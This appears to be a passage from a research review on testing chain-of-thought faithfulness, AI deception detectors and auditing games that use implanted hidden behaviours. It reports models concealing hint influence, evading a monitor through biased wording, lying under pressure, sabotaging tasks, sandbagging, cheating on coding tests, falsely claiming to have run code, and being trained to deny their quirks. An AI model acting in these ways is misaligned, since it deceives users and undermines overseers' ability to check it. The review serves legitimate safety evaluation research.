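In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test labels explanations unfaithful when they are only incomplete. Any short text has to leave out most of what happened inside the model, possibly including the hint. When they ran the test on three small models, it labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful. They then tried two other tests on the chains that had failed.

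In one test, they replaced the chain of thought with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered and the chain passed. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed chains passed this test, and 60% did for one combination of model and hint. In the other test, they trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that mattered.

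The forgetting test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought, so it mostly covers chains that failed the three-dots test. The three-dots test excludes empty or garbled chains, which were common for one model after it saw a hint.

Passing either test shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but not that it gave the real reason. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a bad argument for B, and the model then answers B because of that argument. Someone who reads the argument would not learn that the professor's opinion led to it.

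Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains of thought for each question to see whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. With the professor hint, the probability that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two models. Sampling more chains made little difference when the hint was in attached data or when black squares marked the answer.

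The 90% figure is compatible with a low chance that any single chain mentions the hint. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time, but a person who read only one chain would miss the hint 87% of the time. The figure also excludes questions on which too few of the 128 samples switched to the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava conclude only that a missing mention does not prove unfaithfulness. The evidence supports this, but it would not justify relying on a single chain of thought to learn what swayed the model.

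### Influences that never change the answer

A hint can work through many small changes in the reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Thought Branches* by moving reasoning from one prompt to another. They began with chains of thought in which a DeepSeek model had followed a professor's wrong hint without mentioning it. They gave the first sentence of such a chain to the same model with no hint in the prompt, had it complete the reasoning 100 times, and counted how often it chose the hinted answer. They then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

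The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the chain rather than jumping at any one sentence. When given the biased reasoning but no hint, the model continued it without flagging anything wrong. In the full set of chains, the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". No single sentence is clearly false, but the hint affects which facts the model recalls and whether it rechecks them.

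A test that compares two single answers will often miss an effect like this. Suppose a hint raises the chance of answer B from 10% to 40%. The model will move from another answer to B in 36% of paired runs (0.9 × 0.4). The test would drop the question in the other 64%, even though the hint has the same effect each time.

Macar and colleagues avoid this by running each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. But they too kept only questions where the hint mattered, selecting 40 on which it raised the chance of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they then picked by hand one chain of thought that didn't mention the hint. The gradual rise therefore applies to fairly strong hints that the model didn't mention, and weaker hints could work differently.

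They also tested an influence closer to those that an auditor would worry about. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, and varied only the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such decisions, but the name changed which other reasons appeared in the reasoning. An auditor who read one rejection would find a common, normal-looking reason, such as being overqualified, and would have to compare many chains for different names to see the pattern. Even this study needed answers that varied, so it covers eight prompts on which the model answered yes about 46% of the time and leaves out applicants whom the model always rejects.

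In real use, nobody has planted a hint, and the auditor may not know which part of the prompt to vary. The hint test is also hard to apply when the response has no short answer that could change. If a user asks for a business plan and mentions that their boss prefers one supplier, the preference could shape every paragraph without changing anything that a script could compare.

### Predicting answers to related questions

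*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, introduced in the first section, does without switches by testing whether a model's explanations help observers predict its other answers. Five other language models act as observers. Each sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related question, once with the model's explanation and once without. The score is the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removes:

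gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. This removed 9.55 of the 27.5 points of error, a gain of about 35%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

The pairs come from seven datasets. Six are tables in which each row describes a person, for example a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may resign. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* sorts numbers such as age into bands, removes duplicate rows and pairs people who differ in at most two features. It skips anyone with fewer than ten such neighbours, and anyone whose neighbours nearly all have the same true outcome. The seventh dataset contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, and its pairs involve the same types of people in different numbers.

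The test selects pairs regardless of whether the model changes its answer, so it counts stable answers as well as switches. It also still works if models become harder to sway with hints, which would leave the hint test with fewer questions to score. But the rule about neighbours excludes people with unusual combinations of features. A hospital might most want an explanation for a patient unlike any other in its records, and the test would skip that patient. In an experiment with one model, the gain also fell as the paired cases became less alike.

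Much of the gain may not come from anything specific to the model. When the researchers swapped in explanations from other companies' models that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 models fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across all five model families, the drop was between 1.7 and 4.3 points. Other models may explain an answer well because they reason in similar ways, or the observers may benefit from any sensible explanation. This drop is therefore the safer estimate of how much a model's explanations reveal about it that an outsider could not have guessed.

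Averages also hide bad cases. Between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The average gain was 43% on a diabetes dataset but 6% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (a gain of −30%).

Most of these results concern explanations that the models wrote for users. The researchers also tested the Qwen models' raw chains of thought, which were about five times as long as those explanations but helped observers less.

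## Deception detectors and the cases nobody can label

A model's reasoning can omit something by accident, but it can also be an attempt to mislead the reader. Researchers are therefore developing deception detectors, methods for telling when a model is trying to deceive someone, ideally even when its words look innocent. To test a detector, they need responses they know are deceptive and others they know are honest. A false statement is not enough to show deception, because a model can also be mistaken, play a part or repeat a habit from training.

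### How a linear probe works

Many detectors that look inside a model are linear probes. A probe takes the list of numbers that represents a token at a chosen layer, x1 to xn, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + wn × xn + b

A high score means "probably deceptive". Training finds the weights that best separate two sets of examples.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes a common way to create those sets. Researchers present the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's own reply under two different instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. They ignore the last five tokens so the probe cannot learn from whether the finished statement is true. To score a new response, they average the probe's scores over its tokens. Testers then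 choose a threshold, often one that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed.

A probe trained this way may detect the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree, when both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

If a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive, labeling responses as honest or deceptive by instruction is correct for only 77.5% of them, assuming equal numbers of each instruction. In a control experiment, probes could still distinguish the two instructions when the responses made no claim that could be a lie.

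### Why the labels are hard to get

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test these detectors properly. They are concerned with strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Their argument has five steps:

1. People can rely on a detector to catch strategic deception only if there is evidence that it does.
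2. To get this evidence, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest.
3. The right label depends on what the model believes and wants, because a deceiver, an actor and a creature of habit could all produce the same words.
4. The beliefs and goals of current models are hard to establish. What a model seems to believe changes with the prompt, nobody knows which goals it has, and a chatbot that only talks cannot be caught acting against its words.
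5. Researchers therefore lack the examples, and cannot yet show that any detector works on the cases that matter most.

This argument is about evidence, and it doesn't rule out that some existing detector already works. Its fourth step is the most debatable. Smith and colleagues treat a model as believing something to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour. They then describe three problems with applying this definition to deception.

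Deception is hard to label partly because deceptive behaviour may be a conditioned reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of an opossum, which misleads predators by playing dead without planning to. Their AI example is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications, which a second copy of the model then approved or rejected. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely, but say further experiments are needed to find out. Until then, nobody can say whether a deception detector should flag the model.

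Role-play is also ambiguous. In a prompt from MASK, a test of honesty described below, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, adding stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest because the reply contradicts facts in the prompt. But the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. They acknowledge that a model may not consider whether a prompt is realistic until someone asks.

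Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt really changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" is a mistake rather than a lie. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. With MASK prompts, Gemini almost always dropped its role when told it could stop role-playing. Two test prompts that both produce false statements can therefore need different labels.

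### What MASK leaves without a label

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models lie under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples gives the model a reason, such as a job as a company's spokesperson, to lie about a fact. For most examples, the researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times. If the answer is yes or no, they add two indirect questions as a check. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief. A response under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief and as honest if it agrees.

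Some responses get neither label, because the model was evasive under pressure or had no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues keep these in the total when they report how often a model lies. But someone testing a detector on MASK has no label to check these responses against, and can score only the rest. The table shows how much that leaves out for five models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Unlabelled responses out of 1,500 (approximate) |
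|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 342 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 387 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 506 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 756 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 1,095 |

Ren and colleagues report evasion and missing beliefs as one category, but the minimum share of evasive answers can be worked out from their other figures. GPT-4o's belief was correct in 78.6% of examples, so it lacked a belief in at most 21.4%. Since 34% of its examples were unlabelled, at least 12% of all examples must be evasive answers. An auditor would want to know about some of these, since dodging a question can mislead people, but MASK deliberately covers only explicit falsehoods.

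Ren and colleagues also tried a very simple detector on GPT-4o. After each response, they asked a follow-up question designed to take the model out of its role and let it admit to lying. Its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the labelled cases. These make up 66.3% of all cases, so the bounds from the first section are:

lower bound = 0.663 × 83.6% = 55.4%

upper bound = 55.4% + 33.7% = 89.1%

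The detector was therefore right on somewhere between 55% and 89% of GPT-4o's responses if MASK's labels are correct, but they aren't always. When people checked 150 examples by hand, the final labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

The bounds also assume that every unlabelled response was either deceptive or honest. This is less safe than assuming that an explanation of a disputed sentence has a true score. Smith and colleagues think there may be no fact about which of several similar beliefs a model holds. If so, some of the unlabelled responses have no correct label.

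Before this stage, MASK had already used a language model to filter out prompts that were unrealistic, fictional or ambiguous, or that did not get a deceptive response. Nearly every example was then reviewed by hand, and the unconvincing ones were removed or improved. The paper does not report how many prompts were removed. This filtering makes the remaining labels clearer but also favours situations in which lying is easy to provoke and recognise.

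### Liars' Bench and lies that someone can confirm

Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive responses that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, defines a lie as a statement that the model believes is false. The *aletheia retrospective*, from the research group EleutherAI, explains how a lie-detection contest in July 2026 applied this definition. The organisers asked a model the same question several times without pressure, and labelled a later response as a lie if it contradicted the model's consistent answer. If the model's answers vary, it has no belief for a later response to contradict, so this method can't label that response as a lie.

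*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) checked the labels in one part of Liars' Bench. There, a response counts as a lie if the model answers a question correctly in neutral wording but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. A second model disputed the official answer for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would seem to catch only 66% of lies and clear 87% of honest responses. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, would be 76.5%. The true effect is probably smaller, because a model can contradict its earlier answer even if the official answer is wrong. Cooney and colleagues say they are unsure how much the errors matter.

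To study false claims of ignorance in a small test, EleutherAI researchers asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each. They kept 120 questions, 60 that it got right every time and 60 that it got wrong every time, and discarded the rest. The discarded questions included those Gemma answered correctly only sometimes, for which it is least clear whether "I don't know" would be a lie.

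They then gave all 120 questions the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. Three judge models still separated the lies from the honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5. The replies were identical, so nothing in them could have shown the judges which were lies. The evidence suggests the judges relied on whether they knew the answers themselves, since models tend to know the same things. A detector can therefore do fairly well on clear cases without detecting anything about the model's honesty.

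Other test sets, like the circuit benchmarks, keep only the items that the model gets right. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discards questions that the model answers incorrectly in its normal role, so every remaining question covers something the model has shown it knows. This filter is sensible, but it leaves out lies about anything the model sincerely gets wrong.

Confirming a lie requires showing that the model believes the opposite of what it said. Cooney and colleagues, building on Smith and colleagues, point out that this is itself a kind of lie detection. Test builders can therefore include only lies that some method has already exposed. Nobody can count the rest, so the true coverage is unknown.

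The method used to select cases also favours detectors that use a similar method. When Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie, they kept only responses where the chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief. A judge that read the chain of thought then had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for the other detectors. They attribute this lead partly to how they selected the responses.

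### Five ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five ways to avoid these problems. They find all of them useful but think that none is enough.

| Approach | Why it might help | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Detect any statement the model believes is false | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Habits, fiction and changed beliefs make these labels ambiguous too |
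| Take labels from the chain of thought | A written plan to deceive is clear evidence | Deception that the model does not write down counts as honest |
| Train a known belief into a model that will lie about it | The builder knows what the belief is meant to be | Someone must still check that the model holds it, which is harder if the model hides it |
| Study deception found in ordinary use | An agent's actions may contradict its words | There are more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there |
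| Hope that detectors trained on simple lies generalise | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can check without realistic examples |

Testing for falsehood can label harmless statements as lies. In an example that EleutherAI takes from Liars' Bench, a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, says it will answer deceptively for the exercise, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The final claim fits the benchmark's definition of a lie, but it would mislead nobody. The definition can also miss real deception. An agent reporting on a long task could leave out a failure or describe it misleadingly without making any clearly false claim.

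Smith and colleagues accept using the chain of thought to label deception in current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out a plan. But if every deceptive example contains such a plan, the test cannot show whether a detector responds to deception or to text about deception. More capable models may also have less need to write their plans down, or may learn not to.

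*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests detectors on false answers from models already in use, whose developers trained them to censor certain subjects. Asking the model to classify its own answer worked well, and probes were an effective alternative that needed little compute. The false answers are more realistic than invented scenarios, but they do not show whether the deception is strategic, because a censored answer may be a trained reflex, like the wording of the loan summaries.

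### What an imperfect detector is good for

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a detector will be one of several auditing tools. It could be useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying, because people would use an alarm only to decide where to look more closely. The strong hope, which they consider far from achievable, is that a detector will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has a certain harmful goal.

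This is a good reply to the labelling problem when a detector raises an alarm. Testers can label whether an agent sabotaged a task without settling what it believed, and a detector that helps find sabotage is worth having. The reply is weaker when the detector finds nothing, since it may never have been tested on the kind of deception that is present. Smith and colleagues also think a detector with any signal at all would be useful, but they say people would need evidence that it works before taking costly action because of an alarm, such as pausing a model's release.

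*Telling FIBS* (2026) offers the best recent support for the weak hope. It trains probes to recognise falsehoods and tests them on AI agents that sabotage tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a separate model that read the agent's text. It also flagged more than the agent did when asked to monitor itself or report what it had done. The advantage was smaller when measured by AUROC, with the probes ahead on two of the three largest models. Training on simple falsehoods therefore transferred to detecting harmful actions.

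### From simple lies to realistic ones

Other 2026 results on transfer are less encouraging. The table compares scores on familiar kinds of deception with scores on kinds the detector wasn't trained on.

| Detector | Measure | Familiar deception | Unfamiliar deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained to spot lies | AUROC | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |
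| Probes in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) | AUROC | 0.87–0.95 | 0.61–0.87 |
| Standard probe tested by Cooney and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that Cooney and colleagues trained on answers to "did you lie?" | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings, trained detectors on half the types of lie and tested them on the rest. On the new types, the detectors did barely better than asking the untrained model. The labels may partly explain this. A GPT-5 judge that reviewed them to remove borderline cases changed about 25% overall, and 46% for the type in which a model judges a message differently if told that it wrote the message itself. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of their "lies" may be reflexes or the result of changed beliefs. If so,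 a detector that failed to flag them was not necessarily wrong, so the labelling problem makes both good and bad results hard to interpret.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* finds that information useful for detecting deception is often present in the model's activity. Probes trained on other data did worst on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Their AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on sandbagging examples. To get the higher score, an auditor would already need labelled examples of the deception they were looking for.

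Cooney and colleagues took their unfamiliar cases from models trained to hide a habit or belief. The standard probe's balanced accuracy on these cases was 0.52, close to guessing, but its AUROC was 0.75, so it usually ranked lies above honest answers. A poorly placed threshold explains part of the low accuracy. Cooney and colleagues also found a threshold problem in a 2025 probe study, which had reported catching 96% of lies in a role-playing test at a 1% false-alarm rate. When they repeated the study and corrected how the released code set the threshold, the figure fell to 73.2%.

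Even among existing test sets, a probe's score on one is a poor guide to its score on another. Natarajan and colleagues found that the same probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on the convincing game set from Liars' Bench, but 0.374 on MASK questions about well-known facts. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The convincing game also inspired the experiment in which Gemini was told that it was Qwen, so some of the "lies" behind the 0.984 may be statements the model had come to believe. Matching probes to particular types of deception raised the average over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.797. But Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, so 0.797 is closer to an upper bound than an estimate for an auditor who doesn't know which type of deception to expect.

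*AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on the records of AI agents that use tools under pressure. Its probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979 (1 is perfect) on records from Gemini. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive records, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Even at the stricter setting, if each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of honest records with 50 turns would contain at least one. The probe read the activity of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's text, so the result does not show what a probe would find inside Gemini.

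## Auditing tests built from implanted behaviours

Many tests of auditing methods avoid the labelling problem by using implanted behaviours, hidden habits that researchers deliberately train into a model. These tests cover only behaviours that somebody can describe and reliably trigger, and the training may make these behaviours easier or harder to find than habits a model learns by accident.

### The auditing game

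In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model. A second group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, investigates the model with a given set of tools. The value of a tool is its uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

People played the first auditing games. In a 2025 game, three of four teams found that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. But games with people are slow, and a player who has learned the answer can't play the same game again, so researchers have started using AI agents as the investigators.

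Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models for such agents to investigate. They started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, gave it the identity of a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and chose 14 behaviours. One version of PRISM-4 flatters users, one invents citations about AI safety, one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They implanted each behaviour in two ways:

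- In transcript training, the model learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- In document training, it learned from 40,000 invented documents about researchers discovering the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of the models then confessed to their implanted behaviours when asked, which would be unrealistic for a model that was hiding something. Sheshadri and colleagues collected confessions, rewrote them to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, they used a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. This made the models confess less often. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

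The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each target and tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
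|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion: the target continues many raw texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling: the target writes many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling: the target continues many replies that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
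| Honesty steering, which changes the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, though tools that read or change the internals sometimes helped on particular behaviours. With chat alone, for example, the investigator identified one document-trained model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. But automated prefilling and automated text completion each succeeded in 15.

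Allowing ten guesses makes the test easier than a real audit, where a list with nine false accusations would cause trouble. But the scoring is too strict about quirks Llama had before the training. An investigator that reports one gets no credit, even if the problem is real. With only 14 behaviours, a tool that reliably reveals one more of them gains about seven percentage points.

### Tools that work alone but do not help the agent

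A full investigation takes a lot of resources, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool by itself. They ran it on fixed prompts and checked whether a model could guess the implanted behaviour from the output, or whether individual pieces of the output were strong evidence of the behaviour. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

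In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-completion tool, the investigator agent never used it, even though it was useful. The automated version helped because it produced 20 or 100 varied inputs in one call.

Tools also distracted agents. The investigator found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri's summaries. It relied on the summaries and questioned the target about a third as often. The summaries did help it detect agreement with users' mistakes, which it found in 41 runs instead of 17. Honesty steering distracted agents too, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

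Finally, an agent could have good evidence and fail to see what it meant. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passes only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

Testing a tool by itself therefore leaves out the step of drawing a conclusion from its output, so the score can overstate how useful the tool is to anyone who has to take that step. Part of the gap may be due to this investigator, though. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model might use the same tools better.

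### The effect of the training method

Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confessing. The average fell to 22.2% on transcript-trained models with the stronger training, KTO. On this harder group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

The best tool, automated text completion, succeeded 58.0% of the time overall, but 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two document-trained groups. Since the four groups are the same size, it must have averaged about 31% on the transcript-trained models. On a benchmark with only document-trained models, it would have scored about 85% without anyone dropping a case.

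The methods that use internal activity were just as sensitive to the kind of training. On document-trained models with the milder confession training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best resembles a future model with a hidden problem, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds.

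Training can also add unintended quirks. The first KTO models often continued past the end of their own reply and invented the user's next message. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues checked, and they traced it to a bug that affected 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. They fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An investigator that noticed the invented messages would have found a real behaviour of the model, but the benchmark would not have counted it.

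### Traces that training leaves behind

An implanted behaviour usually comes from a short burst of training on a single subject, whereas a natural habit forms alongside everything else a model learns. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the trained model's internal activity with the original model's, and found that amplifying the average difference was often enough to reveal the implanted behaviour. An auditor looking for a natural habit may find no such trace, and may have no earlier version of the model to compare.

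But some implanted behaviours are less artificial. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., October 2025) used document training to give Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It tested 24 false facts, usually one per model. The models often used the false fact in related tasks, defended it in arguments and represented it internally much as they did true statements.

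Training did not fully implant beliefs that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The belief also differed from genuine knowledge in the model's internal activity. A test built from implausible beliefs may therefore be easier for methods that look inside the model than a test built from plausible ones.

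Slocum and colleagues also excluded responses that did not clearly favour the true or the false version. On one set of questions about events after the model's training data ended, the trained models declined to answer 20% of the time and the original model 50%, and the scores cover only the answers. This exclusion is reasonable for measuring what a model says when it commits to an answer, but hesitation could also be a sign of a partly adopted belief.

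In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) implanted the same behaviours in several ways to see how much the training method matters. A model organism is a model with an implanted behaviour. They trained 61 small models to have false beliefs about cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed the behaviour about equally often. If one version was still easier to read, the strength of the behaviour was unlikely to be the reason.

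The most realistic way to implant a behaviour was to edit the data in one stage of the model's original training, so that the model learned the behaviour along with everything else. Activation oracles led an investigator to the right behaviour in about 11% of attempts on these models, compared with 41% across all directly trained models. The rate was also low, at 16%, for models that learned the behaviour from another trained model's ordinary replies. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that such replies lack the unnatural style of purpose-made training data.

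Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in unrelated data weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues compared mixed and unmixed versions in eight cases, and their results do not support mixing as a simple fix. It made the activation oracles substantially less accurate in two cases, more accurate in two and about the same in four.

The main results also exclude a group of document-trained models whose submarine behaviour an AI investigator could often guess from their ordinary replies alone. This makes sense, since finding a behaviour that anybody could see doesn't show that a tool works. Sparse autoencoders appear only in an appendix because they gave little usable signal, so the main comparison shows the tools that worked better. All the models were small and the behaviours harmless, so the results are only limited evidence of how well the tools would find a secret loyalty in a large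 model.

Narrow training can make a test too hard as well as too easy. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, which shows the words that a model's internal activity favours partway through its computation. The lens revealed more in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and more of their chat quality (0.61). These correlations are rough because there were so few models, but they suggest that a tool may fail on an implanted behaviour because the training damaged the model. They also checked 11 earlier projects with implanted behaviours and found that none included a full test of whether the models kept their chat quality.

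### Seven of thirteen behaviours

An implanted behaviour can also be too faint to use. Kane, Jiao and colleagues encountered this problem in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026). They reason that a model with a hidden habit should need less training to show it openly. They train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small, random share of its adjustable numbers change, then compare it with a control model that lacks the habit and gets the same training. If too few numbers can change, neither model learns the behaviour, and if all of them can, both do. In between, the model with the hidden habit should learn it better than the control.

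To test this on models they had not built themselves, they took AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, with the original Qwen3-14B as the control. Before the experiment they registered two conditions that a model had to meet:

1. It shows its behaviour on more than 50% of prompts designed to trigger it.
2. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate minus the control's rate is above 20 percentage points.

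The second condition is stricter than requiring a 20-point gap. Suppose a model shows its behaviour on 60% of trigger prompts and the control shows it on 30%. With 100 prompts each, the 30-point gap has an interval from about 17 to 43, so the model fails. With 400 prompts each, the interval runs from about 23 to 37, and the same model passes. A behaviour can fail because it is weak, because ordinary models share it, or because the testers used too few prompts.

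Seven of the 13 models screened passed. The new method then separated all seven from the control, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adjustable numbers could change. The list of screened models doesn't include the fourteenth AuditBench behaviour, becoming peppier as a conversation goes on.

A clean test needs a screen like this. If a model hardly ever shows its behaviour, and the method finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the method failed or the training did. If the control behaves in the same way, there is no difference to detect. Registering the rule in advance also prevented Kane and colleagues from choosing the models on which their method happened to work. But the six failures would have tested things that the seven successes could not:

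| Behaviour that failed the screen | What it could have tested |
|---|---|
| Hides AI-welfare messages in text it believes is synthetic training data | A trigger that depends on what the model thinks its output is for |
| Subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests | A slight slant that shows only across many answers |
| Subtly promotes itself | The same, in everyday summaries and recommendations |
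| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | An exaggerated form of a common fault |
| Flatters users | The same, where praise is often appropriate |
| Writes reward functions that an AI could exploit | A planted flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake |

The scoring may have contributed to some of these failures. For the Russia behaviour, a balanced answer with a neutral conclusion scored 0 under the judge's instructions. A model that moved from a mildly critical conclusion to a neutral one would have shown a slant, but its answer would still have scored 0.

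Some of the excluded behaviours are easy to find. AuditBench's investigator reliably identified flattery and self-promotion in the Llama versions just by chatting with them, so leaving these behaviours out could have made the test harder in some respects. The screen most clearly removes behaviours that differ only slightly from normal, and a real secret loyalty might well be one of them.

If the method's success rate on the seven is 100%, its rate on all 13 is between 54% and 100%. Kane and colleagues name the six failures in an appendix and refer to "seven AuditBench models" in the main text, but they do not mention the screen in the abstract, where they write that the method "succeeds on a suite of model organisms with hidden behaviours". They say they have not established how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

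They also tried two natural behaviours. One was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to claim that it has run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the adjustable numbers free to change, the model reached 64% of its score with all of them free, compared with 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. This is better evidence that the method works outside the laboratory, but the auditor needs examples of the behaviour before starting. The researchers knew to look for this one because another team had found it with a large automated search. Image researchers have the same difficulty with false cues they don't know about.

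### Testing tools on natural behaviour

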